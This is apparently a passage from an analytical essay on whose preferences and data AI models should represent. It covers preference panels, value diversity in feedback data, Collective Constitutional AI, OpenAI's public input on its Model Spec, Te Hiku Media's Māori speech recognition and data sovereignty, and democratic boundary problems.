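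A second experiment asked who benefits when a particular group chooses. Kirk and colleagues drew a panel from the British or American sample, let it select the model with its highest average rating, and measured how satisfied various populations would be with that model. They repeated this many times with panels of different sizes and kinds. Among the American results:

- Small panels were more likely than large ones to choose a model that served the population badly.
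- Panels of 100 men tended to serve the whole population worse than panels of 100 people of both sexes, and non-men in particular lost out.
- Panels of 100 white people served the population as a whole better than census-matched panels of the same size, but left non-white people worse off.

One likely reason the all-white panels led to higher average satisfaction is that a panel drawn only from the majority identifies the majority's favourite more reliably, and the majority dominates the average. A developer who checked only average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white panel.

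No panel could have chosen a model that everyone preferred. The most popular model in the American sample had a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's first choice when shown with three others, compared with 25 per cent for a random pick. The experiment only selected among finished models, so it doesn't show how much training on one group's ratings would change a model.

### When all the options are alike

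Raters can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, a religious rater has to pick one of them, and that choice is recorded as a preference for a secular reply.

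Recruiting more religious raters won't make up for a model that rarely writes religious replies. Suppose that 2 per cent of a model's replies are religious. A set of four independent replies then has about an 8 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98⁴), so in about 92 per cent of sets, raters can't show a preference between religious and secular replies. If the model never writes a religious reply, no number of raters can show that preference.

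To find out how narrow the options are, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice, with four possible answers in the local language (people in India could also see them in English). Three answers were selected to cover a range of values, and the fourth was an ordinary reply from a Llama model.

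The analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey, one running from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. People in every country were spread widely around the middle of both. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their average scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41 per cent of people scored at least that high on both.

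The 41 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. Each person's score on a dimension comes from only about seven choices, so even people choosing at random would have widely spread scores. The models' scores are averages over many more answers, which makes the models look more alike. A simpler count avoids this problem. When a model produced four answers independently, at least one was traditional only 15 per cent of the time on average, and at least one favoured security 30 per cent of the time. The skew was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional answers.

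As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose asking one model for four answers at once and instructing it to make them "represent diverse values". This raised the two figures to 60 and 53 per cent. They then tested whether models could learn from the more varied options, using PRISM's requests and an AI judge that always favoured one chosen value, such as tradition. When the judge picked from ordinary answers, further training barely moved the models towards that value, even if the answers came from 21 different models. When it picked from the deliberately varied answers, the retrained models beat the originals in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. The judge's preferences were the same throughout, so the difference came from the options.

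The team used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, with raters from the same five countries.

| | Anthropic's HH (2022) | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who gave judgements | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts with at least ten raters | none | none | 2,582 |

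The last row matters because disagreement about an answer is visible only if several people judge the same options. Developers need this kind of data whether they want a model to cover the reasonable views, adopt a requested one or reflect how common each view is in a population. Still, the instruction to be diverse lets the model choose which values to include, and it may miss views that were rare in its training data.

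### Collective Constitutional AI

People can also give a model general principles instead of judging its answers one by one. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to decide which of two answers is better. The developers then train the chatbot on those judgements. Anthropic's staff had compiled the constitution for its Claude models from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) tested what would happen if members of the public wrote the constitution.

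A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, but could not match them by race. Huang and colleagues also screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed this would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42 per cent may want different things from a chatbot.

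Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation to participants, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants had to vote on at least 30 before adding any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not satisfy, leaving 275 statements.

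Software then sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agreed with it. An invented example shows how this differs from a simple majority vote:

| | Larger group (80% of people) | Smaller group (20%) | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% agree | 40% agree | 80% agree | 0.36 |
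| Statement B | 75% agree | 75% agree | 75% agree | 0.56 |

A majority vote would rank A first, but B has the higher score. The lowest score among the statements included was 0.723, which requires about 85 per cent agreement in each group if both agree equally. The rule lets a minority block a principle it dislikes but doesn't help it to pass one of its own. It protects only the groups that the software finds, so people who are a small part of both groups, as disabled people might be, cannot block anything.

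Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the concepts overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, including for disabled people, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

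The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They scored equally well on language and mathematics tests, and human raters noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question lacks information, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model gave reasons why scientists consider it real, while the other model refused to answer. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution, so the link between particular principles and these changes is plausible but unproven.

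The public's model also matched American opinion slightly less well, scoring two or three points lower on OpinionQA for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. People may want a chatbot to say something different from what they would say themselves, so a poor match with a poll doesn't always mean that a model fails to represent the public.

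Klingefjord and colleagues object that many of the statements were too vague to guide a model. One statement with broad support was "The AI should always do the right thing", and people who voted for it may have meant very different things.

### OpenAI's public input, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. A third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English. They each ranked four answers to each of at least five sensitive requests. Three of the four answers reflected different opinions about the best response, so that the options would not be too similar.

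An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced this model, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Model Spec. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

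Researchers and AI models drafted changes based on these disagreements, and an internal review decided which to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants showed substantial support for allowing more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had done more research and product work.

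The refusal on political content has a reasonable basis. Participants considered each request on its own, and a message that seems harmless in a single conversation could be harmful if a campaign sent millions of versions. But the company decided which risks outweighed the participants' wishes, and it did not ask them about the final wording.

The successor project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), tried to record the reasons behind the preferences. The same participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests remained. OpenAI released the full set and a core version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request.

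For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full set was to explain the Islamic context, and another was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The core version includes neither criterion. Hitzig and colleagues say the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

A test of CoVal's criteria on new answers included 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60 per cent of comparisons. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, about 75 per cent of the time. CoVal is a research dataset, and its release did not commit OpenAI to adopting any of the criteria.

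### Information, influence and legitimacy

A sample of people can give developers *information* about what people want and have experienced. It can have *influence*, meaning that its answers change the model. It can also give the result *legitimacy*, meaning that the people affected have a reason to accept it even if they would have chosen differently. A project can achieve one of these without the others.

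For gathering good information, including a wide range of people matters more than matching their shares of the population, because a few people may know something that the rest do not. In a trial by Klingefjord and colleagues, a chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. Participants then judged which of two considerations was wiser in that situation. Considerations from women who had themselves sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these women as experts. In a simple poll, their experience would have counted only in proportion to their numbers.

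Influence can be unequal even in a proportional sample. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) describes AI agents that debate policy on behalf of individual people. The agents reliably moved policies towards the preferences of those they represented, but they had more influence when told to be wordier or less cooperative. People who are good at instructing an agent could therefore gain more say than others.

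Klingefjord and colleagues argue that paid feedback has little legitimacy because a small group of contractors follows instructions from an even smaller group of employees. Of the participants in their own method, 89 per cent considered the result fair even if others had not voted their value the wisest. Most of the 746 people in Prabhu's study preferred taking part themselves to being represented by an agent. Using agents still closed 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness between giving input to a single AI model and taking part directly.

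Both figures come from participants, so they don't show whether anyone outside the sample would accept the result. Matching the sample to the census wouldn't show this either, because resembling a population doesn't give people the authority to decide for it. Kirk and colleagues call even their own form of participation "thin", because the people who provide feedback don't usually share in the profits. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the limits of its 2025 exercise, partly because people find the automated steps hard to interpret. The company could easily have shown participants the final wording, but letting them overrule its internal review would have been a much larger step.

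## Te reo Māori speech recognition: who may speak for a community

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, builds speech recognisers that transcribe te reo Māori, the language of the country's Indigenous people. Language experts from the community can block the release of its AI models. By contrast, when OpenAI asked about a thousand people for their preferences, it kept the final decision for itself. OpenAI's Whisper (2022) also transcribes te reo Māori, but OpenAI trained it on audio from the web. Comparing the two approaches helps show what a community's approval adds to accuracy.

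### Recordings from the far north

Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, who all work at Te Hiku Media, report in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (2024) that about 71,000 people speak te reo Māori fluently and 190,000 can hold a conversation in it. They describe attempts to eradicate the language in favour of English from the late nineteenth century, and efforts to revive it since the 1970s.

Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) tells the station's history. The station began in 1990, belongs jointly to five iwi (tribes) and for years broadcast interviews with elders so that listeners could hear the local form of the language. In May 2013 a meeting of elders and other native speakers gave it the mission of spreading the language "unique to the homelands" of the region. The station later digitised thousands of hours of recordings and decided to build a speech recogniser because transcribing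 them by hand was very slow.

A recogniser learns from recordings paired with their text, so Te Hiku Media ran a campaign, Kōrero Māori, in which people read phrases aloud. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, producing over 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. That is about seven minutes per person. The first recogniser was trained on nearly 400 hours of speech.

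*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data had grown to about 5,000 hours. The staff transcribed recordings from the archive, and a senior language expert reviewed each transcript. The public broadcaster RNZ also agreed to share old radio recordings.

The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate:

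word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) ÷ *N*

Here *S*, *D*, *I* and *N* are the numbers of wrong words, missing words, extra words and words in the correct transcript, respectively. On Te Hiku Media's own test, the error rate fell from 27 per cent for the first model to 10 per cent. NVIDIA, whose software the station uses, reports an accuracy of 92 per cent for te reo Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixes it with English. The station changed the design of the model as well as the data, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the extra recordings alone.

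### The model that wrote *haka mua*

In the far north, native speakers often pronounce *wh* as *h*. They say *hakarongo* ("to listen") but write *whakarongo*, and the early recognisers handled this correctly. Leoni and colleagues recount that a new version lowered the word error rate but sometimes spelled the word as it was pronounced, turning *whakamua* ("forward") into the meaningless *haka mua*.

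The same version confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can mark tense. The language specialists were willing to release a model with this fault, because the sentences remained grammatical, but not one that garbled the local pronunciation, because it would have failed the people it was for. The word error rate doesn't capture this difference, because it counts every wrong word equally.

The team suspected that the problem came from 930 hours of English recordings, which it had added to improve the model in both languages. English normally writes the sound *h* with an *h*, so the model may have learned to ignore the local convention. The team solved the problem by adding about 90 hours of speech from the Kōrero Māori campaign, with many regional accents, and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. The overall error rate also improved again. Broadening the training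 data had apparently made the model less faithful to the speech of the far north, and the staff noticed only because they knew how people there speak.

### A test that favours the elders

Developers often compare recognisers on FLEURS, a test in about a hundred languages in which people read aloud translations of sentences from English Wikipedia articles. Duncan and colleagues examined the Māori part as they would a student's work. They found grammatical mistakes and misplaced accents, and two of the four speakers had poor pronunciation. The translator had translated "heavy" in "heavy traffic" with a word for physical or emotional weight. A recogniser could get a perfect score by reproducing such mistakes.

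Te Hiku Media made its own test, Te Taumata, mostly from interviews and conversations.

| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori part) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |

Native Sound, the most important part of Te Taumata, contains speech from four speakers born before 1930 who learned the language with little influence from English at home. As the recogniser improved on their speech, it got slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on mixed Māori and English, and considerably worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues consider the loss acceptable because restoring the native sound is the community's priority.

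The elders represent the language as the community wants it to sound. They are not a proportional sample of today's speakers, most of whom learned the language later in life or in schools that revived it. Choosing them is partly a statement of an ideal, like the Lynds' choice of Muncie, but Te Hiku Media says so openly.

### What Whisper learned from the web

Chandran (2023) reports in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori. The Māori audio is 0.2 per cent of the total, but more than three times what Te Hiku Media had for its first model. OpenAI has not published the recordings, so outsiders cannot check how much of this audio is fluent Māori, or whether all of it is Māori.

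| System | Test | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku Media, first model | Its own | 27% |
| Te Hiku Media, by 2024 | Its own | 10% |
| Whisper large | FLEURS | 45.7% |
| Whisper large-v2 | FLEURS | 38.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | FLEURS | 36.5% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v1 | FLEURS | 15.6% |

The figures for the first two Whisper models come from OpenAI's 2022 paper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. Those for the last two systems come from ElevenLabs, the voice-software company that sells Scribe. On the same test, Whisper large-v2 had an error rate of only 4.2 per cent in English.

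Te Hiku Media's result in the table is not directly comparable with the others. Conversation is usually harder to transcribe than sentences read aloud, which makes the station's 10 per cent more impressive. But its test comes from the same archive as much of its training data, which gives its model an advantage. Other companies cannot test their systems on Te Taumata because the station does not share it with outsiders, to protect the community's control over it.

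### The objection to Whisper

Te Hiku Media's researchers objected mainly to how OpenAI had obtained the recordings. In a blog post titled *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), they asked where the developers got Indigenous data and "who gave them the right to create a derived work from that data" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called mmitchell proposed retraining Whisper without the Māori recordings. A developer replied that only OpenAI could do this, because only OpenAI had the data, and suggested a partial substitute. Before Whisper transcribes a recording, it predicts a marker for the language. A user can set the probability of the Māori marker to zero, so that Whisper never identifies a recording as Māori.

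This is a poor form of removal because it affects only the copies whose users choose it, leaves everything the model learned in place and takes the tool away from Māori speakers as well. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media replied in the same discussion that the researchers wanted to know what the data was, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it, and that they did not want access to it.

Te Hiku Media has apparently rejected a more accurate model on these grounds. According to Best of AI's summary, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, the station trained Whisper further on Māori and New Zealand English and greatly reduced its errors, but said it would not use the result in its products. Duncan and colleagues likewise say their principles require them to use data collected with proper permission.

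### Indigenous data sovereignty

These objections rest on Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data that comes from them or concerns them, under their own laws and customs. Its supporters often cite Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which says that these peoples have the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions and literatures.

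Consent in face datasets comes from each person photographed. Data sovereignty adds a collective right, because a language belongs to more people than the one speaking. An elder's interview may also contain family history or knowledge that relatives have a duty to protect.

Te Hiku Media applies the principle through a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. The station promises to manage the recordings under Māori custom, respect the people they came from and return any benefit to the source. It does not regard itself as the owner of the recordings. It does not release the data openly, but people can ask for access to it or to the tools. The licence for its speech software forbids surveillance, tracking and the building of Māori datasets, according to Kukutai (2024).

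The station's argument against open release is partly economic. Anyone may use an open dataset, but companies with engineers and computers can gain far more from it than a community without them. A company could train a product on the elders' voices and sell it to their grandchildren. Te Hiku Media writes in the licence that simply opening its tools, data and knowledge would allow Māori to be "colonised digitally".

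### Accurate but unapproved

Suppose Whisper transcribes an elder's radio interview without a mistake. Nobody entitled to speak for the elder's iwi approved of Whisper or its training data. Is the transcript inauthentic?

The transcript is authentic in most respects, because it faithfully records the elder's own words. Windsor and García Carril Puy propose that something is authentic if it has the features it is presented as having. By that definition, the missing approval matters only if somebody presents the transcript as approved. For example, a publisher who called it the iwi's official version would be making a false statement.

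OpenAI may still have wronged the people whose recordings it took. "Unauthorised" describes that wrong better than "inauthentic", because OpenAI could answer a complaint about inauthenticity by saying that the transcripts are accurate. If taking the recordings was unjust, it would still be unjust even if the transcripts had no errors.

Approval is more closely connected with authenticity in two other situations. In the first, a community's conventions determine what counts as accurate. *Whakarongo* is the correct spelling of a word pronounced *hakarongo* only because Māori writers have settled on it, so someone who knows such conventions must write the correct answers for a test. That person has an expert's authority, which is separate from the right to give permission. An outsider with excellent Māori could have the expertise but no right to use the recordings.

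The other situation is speech that a machine presents as somebody's voice. Unlike a transcript, a synthetic voice can say things that nobody ever said. If a company sold a voice as "the voice of Waikato", perfect pronunciation would not make the description true, because it would imply a relationship with the people of Waikato that only they could grant. Even an accurate imitation can be inauthentic without their approval.

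### Whose approval counts

Anyone making the argument from authority has to say who holds that authority, and Māori do not all agree. 1News' *'What is real?'* (2025) reports that the word for "to listen" is *hakarongo* in the Ngāpuhi dialect, *whakarono* in Tūhoe and *whakaroko* in Ngāi Tahu. Duncan and colleagues admit that their test favours the far north. A speech recogniser approved there could work badly for speakers in the south.

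People also disagree about the rules. The Māori technology writer Taiuru proposes five further licences based on Te Hiku Media's and questions whether "Māori data sovereignty" is a suitable term. Companies can go to different bodies for approval. In July 2026, *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (Tukaki, 2026) reported that Google was working on place names with Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the national Māori Language Commission. The Commission, a public body for the whole language, and Te Hiku Media, a station belonging to five iwi, could reasonably give different answers about a place name in the far north.

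Te Hiku Media has better grounds than most organisations to speak for its community. Its iwi own it, trustees represent them, and the elders gave it a mission at a public meeting. In Pitkin's terms, it has some formal authority as well as a likeness to the people it represents. But 84 per cent of the members of these iwi live outside the region, and a meeting of elders and native speakers included few of the learners who now need the technology. Its authority over the station's archive is much stronger than any it has over the language as a whole. A Māori speaker in Auckland who posts lessons online and wants every AI company to use them also has a claim to a say over the language.

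Even within a very small group, people can differ over access to their recordings. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research*, Wong, Wong She and colleagues (2026) recorded five older members of New Zealand's Cantonese-speaking community. One wanted the recordings fully available without further permission, while another allowed their release only after death, so a collective decision could not have respected both wishes.

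These objections weaken the idea that one body can approve an output for all Māori, but they do not entitle OpenAI to decide, and it asked none of the possible representatives. Disagreement over who should grant permission is a reason to ask several groups and to limit each approval to the people and recordings it covers.

### The cost of withholding data

Refusing to share data can leave speakers with worse tools. In its own history, Te Hiku Media acknowledges the related danger that communities which withhold knowledge to prevent exploitation may also keep it from their own people and so stop it being passed on.

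In the study by Wong and colleagues, a volunteer group with little money used Whisper, an open tool, to transcribe 12 hours and 42 minutes of interviews. The volunteers estimated that transcribing them by hand would take 508 hours. Whisper produced a first draft in five hours. On a test passage of nine and a half minutes, the best version had a word error rate of 12.1 per cent.

Most of that success was in English. When a speaker gave the Cantonese and Taishanese for "go to hell", two versions of Whisper wrote "New Zealand or New Zealand". Whisper did worst on Taishanese, the variety with less support. Six of the eight versions also identified the recording's main language as te reo Māori, although they judged this from only the first 30 seconds. The draft still saved many hours, but people who knew the languages had to correct the parts that mattered most for preserving those languages.

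Peter-Lucas Jones, who heads Te Hiku Media, rejects the idea that a poor tool is better than none. In RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names*, he says that "purposefully doing harm to a language is worse than doing nothing at all". Learners copy what they hear, so a popular system that mispronounces words can spread its mistakes. This is a strong argument against poor synthetic voices and pronunciation guides, but a weaker one against rough transcripts that a fluent speaker will correct.

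Refusal also has a limited effect on what large companies can do. ElevenLabs reports an error rate less than half of Whisper's on the Māori part of FLEURS, so commercial systems can improve a great deal while Te Hiku Media's archive stays closed. The station can still control who uses its elders' voices, for what purpose and for whose benefit. Its licence allows sharing on agreed terms. This is better than either open release or complete refusal, provided that requests get a fair and reasonably quick answer.

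The dispute continued in 2026. In June, *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, 2026) reported Māori experts' warnings that, without stronger protections, AI could become a new form of colonisation. In August, *Māori-Led AI* (Tukaki, 2026) described a new partnership that aims to build AI around Māori custom.

### Models for a region

A voice model from the Waikato region, south of Auckland, is a smaller-scale example of these ideas. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, wanted each iwi to be able to have its own voice instead of a single "pan-Māori" one. According to the Waikato Herald, the developers recorded about 2,200 sentences spoken by a local language expert and adjusted the pronunciation to suit what Keegan calls the "Māori ear". Other iwi could use the model as a template.

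*Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026) reports that Keegan decided against releasing the voice model publicly and is discussing its guardianship with the speaker's three iwi. A New Zealand company donated a year of web hosting and computing power, so what happens to the model after that year is a practical question as well as one of principle. One person's voice can represent a region if the people there accept it as theirs, even though it cannot be a sample of the region's speech.

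This arrangement would be hard to copy for Latam-GPT, a language model that Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence is developing with institutions across Latin America. Three iwi can meet to decide about one voice, but Latin America has hundreds of Indigenous peoples with their own claims over their languages, and no comparable meeting could approve a model for the whole region. Local institutions can find texts that a web collection misses, and they know better than a company in California which ones matter. That should help with coverage and fidelity, but contributing documents does not give a university or library the right to speak for the people in them.

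## Which population a model should reflect

Te Hiku Media built its speech recogniser for five iwi, while the makers of Latam-GPT intend it for a whole region. In each of the seven cases, the data or the outputs could be judged against some group of people, even where nobody chose that group deliberately.

| Case | Reference population | Sense of "representative" | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
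| Face datasets | People whose faces the software will analyse | Coverage of skin types, sexes and regions | Error rates, most of all for darker-skinned women |
| Web image collections | In effect, whoever publishes pictures with text | Coverage through sheer size | Locating household photographs; accuracy gaps between world regions, but not gender associations |
| Image generators | A national workforce, users worldwide or an equal mix | Proportion | Little from wider data; later tuning changed who appeared, sometimes absurdly |
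| Descriptions of national cultures | Adult residents of each country | Proportion of survey answers | Mainly knowledge of the mismatch |
| Opinion surveys | A country's adults and groups within it | Proportion | The match with average opinion, often with a loss of spread |
| Human feedback | Paid participants, sometimes matched to a census | Proportion and coverage | Stereotyping, in a model with a publicly written constitution |
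| Te reo Māori speech | Native speakers of the far north | Coverage, a chosen ideal and authority to speak | Word error rate, from 27 to 10 per cent on the station's own test |

The clearest improvements, in the first and last rows, came in tasks with a correct answer. Adding photographs of Senegalese women to a face dataset does not change the right answer for a photograph of a Finn. But if a model must give one answer on a disputed matter of opinion, adding people to the reference population can change what that answer should be.

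### One question, three totals

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to follow the majority view on whether it should share its opinion on religion when asked. Country A has 300 million people, and 70 per cent of them say yes. Country B has 1.4 billion, and 30 per cent say yes. Sixty per cent of the chatbot's users are from Country A, and their views match those of the country as a whole.

| What counts equally | Weight of country A | Share saying yes |
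|---|---|---|
| Persons | 17.6% | 37% |
| Countries | 50% | 50% |
| Users | 60% | 54% |

If *w* is country A's weight, the share saying yes is 0.7*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*), or 0.3 + 0.4*w*, so a majority says yes when *w* is above one half. The chatbot should therefore withhold its opinion if every person counts equally and share it if every user does. If the two countries count equally, the result is a tie.

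More interviews would make the 70 and 30 per cent figures more precise, but even perfect surveys would not determine how much weight each country should get. Giving each country equal weight also makes the result depend on borders. If country B split into two countries with the same opinions, the yes share would fall from 50 to 43 per cent without anybody changing their mind.

### Six candidate populations

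Counting all of humanity is attractive because nobody matters less for where they live or what they can afford. It suits decisions that affect people everywhere, such as whether a model may help someone design a pathogen, but it is a poor guide to local matters. A proportional sample of 100,000 people from around the world would contain, on average, fewer than one fluent speaker of te reo Māori, so almost nobody in it would have a useful opinion on how to spell a Māori word such as *whakarongo*.

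A model's users are easier to reach, and its answers affect them directly. But who uses a model depends on income, internet access and how well the product already works. If a chatbot handles Swahili badly, Swahili speakers will leave, and the remaining users will look better served. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, contrasts elections, which generally give each person one vote, with markets, where people "vote with dollars" and the rich have more influence. Counting users is closer to a market, especially if heavy users supply most of the feedback.

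A model's users can also be the wrong population for it to reflect. When an employer uses a hiring tool, for example, the applicants suffer from its mistakes. Many theorists of democracy favour the *all-affected principle*, that people whom a decision relevantly affects should have some influence over it. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, illustrates it with a school board in Waco, Texas. Icelanders should have no influence over the board's curriculum, but they should have some over the teachers' use of hair spray if it destroys the ozone layer.

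Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, replies that having an interest in a decision does not always give someone a right to help make it. Job candidates have a lot at stake, but nobody would put them on the selection committee. They can demand only that the committee consider them properly. The same distinction applies to data. An applicant can insist that the developer test a hiring tool on people like them, without claiming a vote on who gets the job.

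Miller argues that people *subject* to a body that can enforce its decisions have a stronger claim to a vote, because a vote gives them some protection against domination. A system that decides welfare claims for a government has this power, unlike a chatbot that recommends films.

Citizens of a jurisdiction are a convenient population because they already have elections, courts and a census. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, sees the appeal of matching an AI system to the principles of justice its own society endorses, but gives three reasons this cannot be enough. Some societies support oppressive practices. Even decent societies come into conflict because they disagree about what is right. And advanced AI may be hard to divide by country, much as the internet's basic protocols have remained influential despite national controls.

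Arrhenius gives a harsher example of who is left out when citizenship defines the population. The US government plans a nuclear test and can hold it either where the fallout will harm Americans or where the wind will carry the fallout to Mexico. It holds a referendum of its own citizens, who choose Mexico, and the vote is faultless if only citizens count.

A cultural community is often the best choice of population for language, ritual and heritage, because its conventions partly determine what is correct. It is a worse choice for questions that affect outsiders. It also has no census, so somebody must decide whether it includes learners, people who have moved away and members whom its leaders disown.

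The last candidate is people as they would be after reflection. Gabriel quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should follow what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wished we were. This ideal has an advantage over polls, since majorities have often accepted serious injustices that their descendants condemned. But nobody can survey these hypothetical people. A developer would have to specify which facts they learn, how long they deliberate and with whom, and a devout person and an atheist might reflect for years without agreeing. In practice, the developer would replace people's actual opinions with a forecast of what they would conclude.

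### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

Choosing between these populations by vote requires first deciding who may vote, and a vote on that question would need its own list of voters. This is the boundary problem of democratic theory. Arrhenius quotes the political theorist Frederick Whelan, who described a regression "from which no procedural escape is possible".

It also arises in ordinary politics. In Arrhenius's example, a unionist and an Irish nationalist may both be sincere democrats. They can still disagree about whether a treaty on Northern Ireland needs the consent of Northern Ireland, the whole United Kingdom or the Irish Republic as well, and each can win a fair referendum by choosing who votes.

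Arrhenius thinks Whelan has confused an ideal with a method for making decisions. Who is affected depends on people's interests and the decision's consequences, which are matters for evidence and argument, not a prior vote, just as utilitarians don't vote on what well-being is. Even though the all-affected principle would in practice require a different electorate for every decision, it can still help us judge which workable arrangement comes closest to the ideal.

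This answers the objection of logical impossibility, but somebody still has to judge the evidence about who is affected. For a commercial model, the company usually does this, and it has an interest in keeping the list of affected people short.

Arrhenius mentions in a footnote that the regress would also end once everybody was included. In the two-country example, all 1.7 billion people could vote on the counting rule. If everyone backed the rule that helped their own country's majority, country B would win by 1.4 billion votes to 300 million and choose to count persons, which is the rule that vote would already have used.

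Miller argues that solving the problem requires settling the *domain* (where and to whom a decision applies) and the *scope* (which issues a body may decide), as well as who the people are. Oxford City Council decides on rubbish collection but not on health services, and nobody thinks this is undemocratic. When the people and the decision do not match, changing the domain or scope may work better than adding people.

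The chatbot's policy on religion could follow the majority in each country. Then 70 per cent of people in each country would get the policy they prefer. A "no" for everyone would suit 63 per cent of the 1.7 billion people, and a "yes" 37 per cent. The policy on help with pathogens can't be divided by country in this way, because a lax setting in one country endangers the other.

*Who Should Decide?* (2024) goes further and argues that no general principle can determine who should have a say, because the answer depends on the purpose of each practice. A rejected suitor is deeply affected by someone's choice of spouse but gets no vote on it. A university might reasonably let either a whole department or a small committee with outside experts choose a new lecturer. If this is right, it is a mistake to look for a single population that a general-purpose model should reflect, because the same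 chatbot checks spelling, explains vaccines and discusses abortion, and each task may call for a different group or for none.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum says the designer of any such system must make three decisions, and choosing a population is the first. *Standing* is who counts, *measurement* is how to find out what they value, and *aggregation* is how to combine the results. Society's values cannot settle these questions, because all three must be answered before anyone knows what those values are.

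How preferences are measured can change the result even when everyone agrees on the population. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project in which residents helped train an image generator for public spaces. They proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and inclusivity. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and the project used majority vote to assign each pair a single preference.

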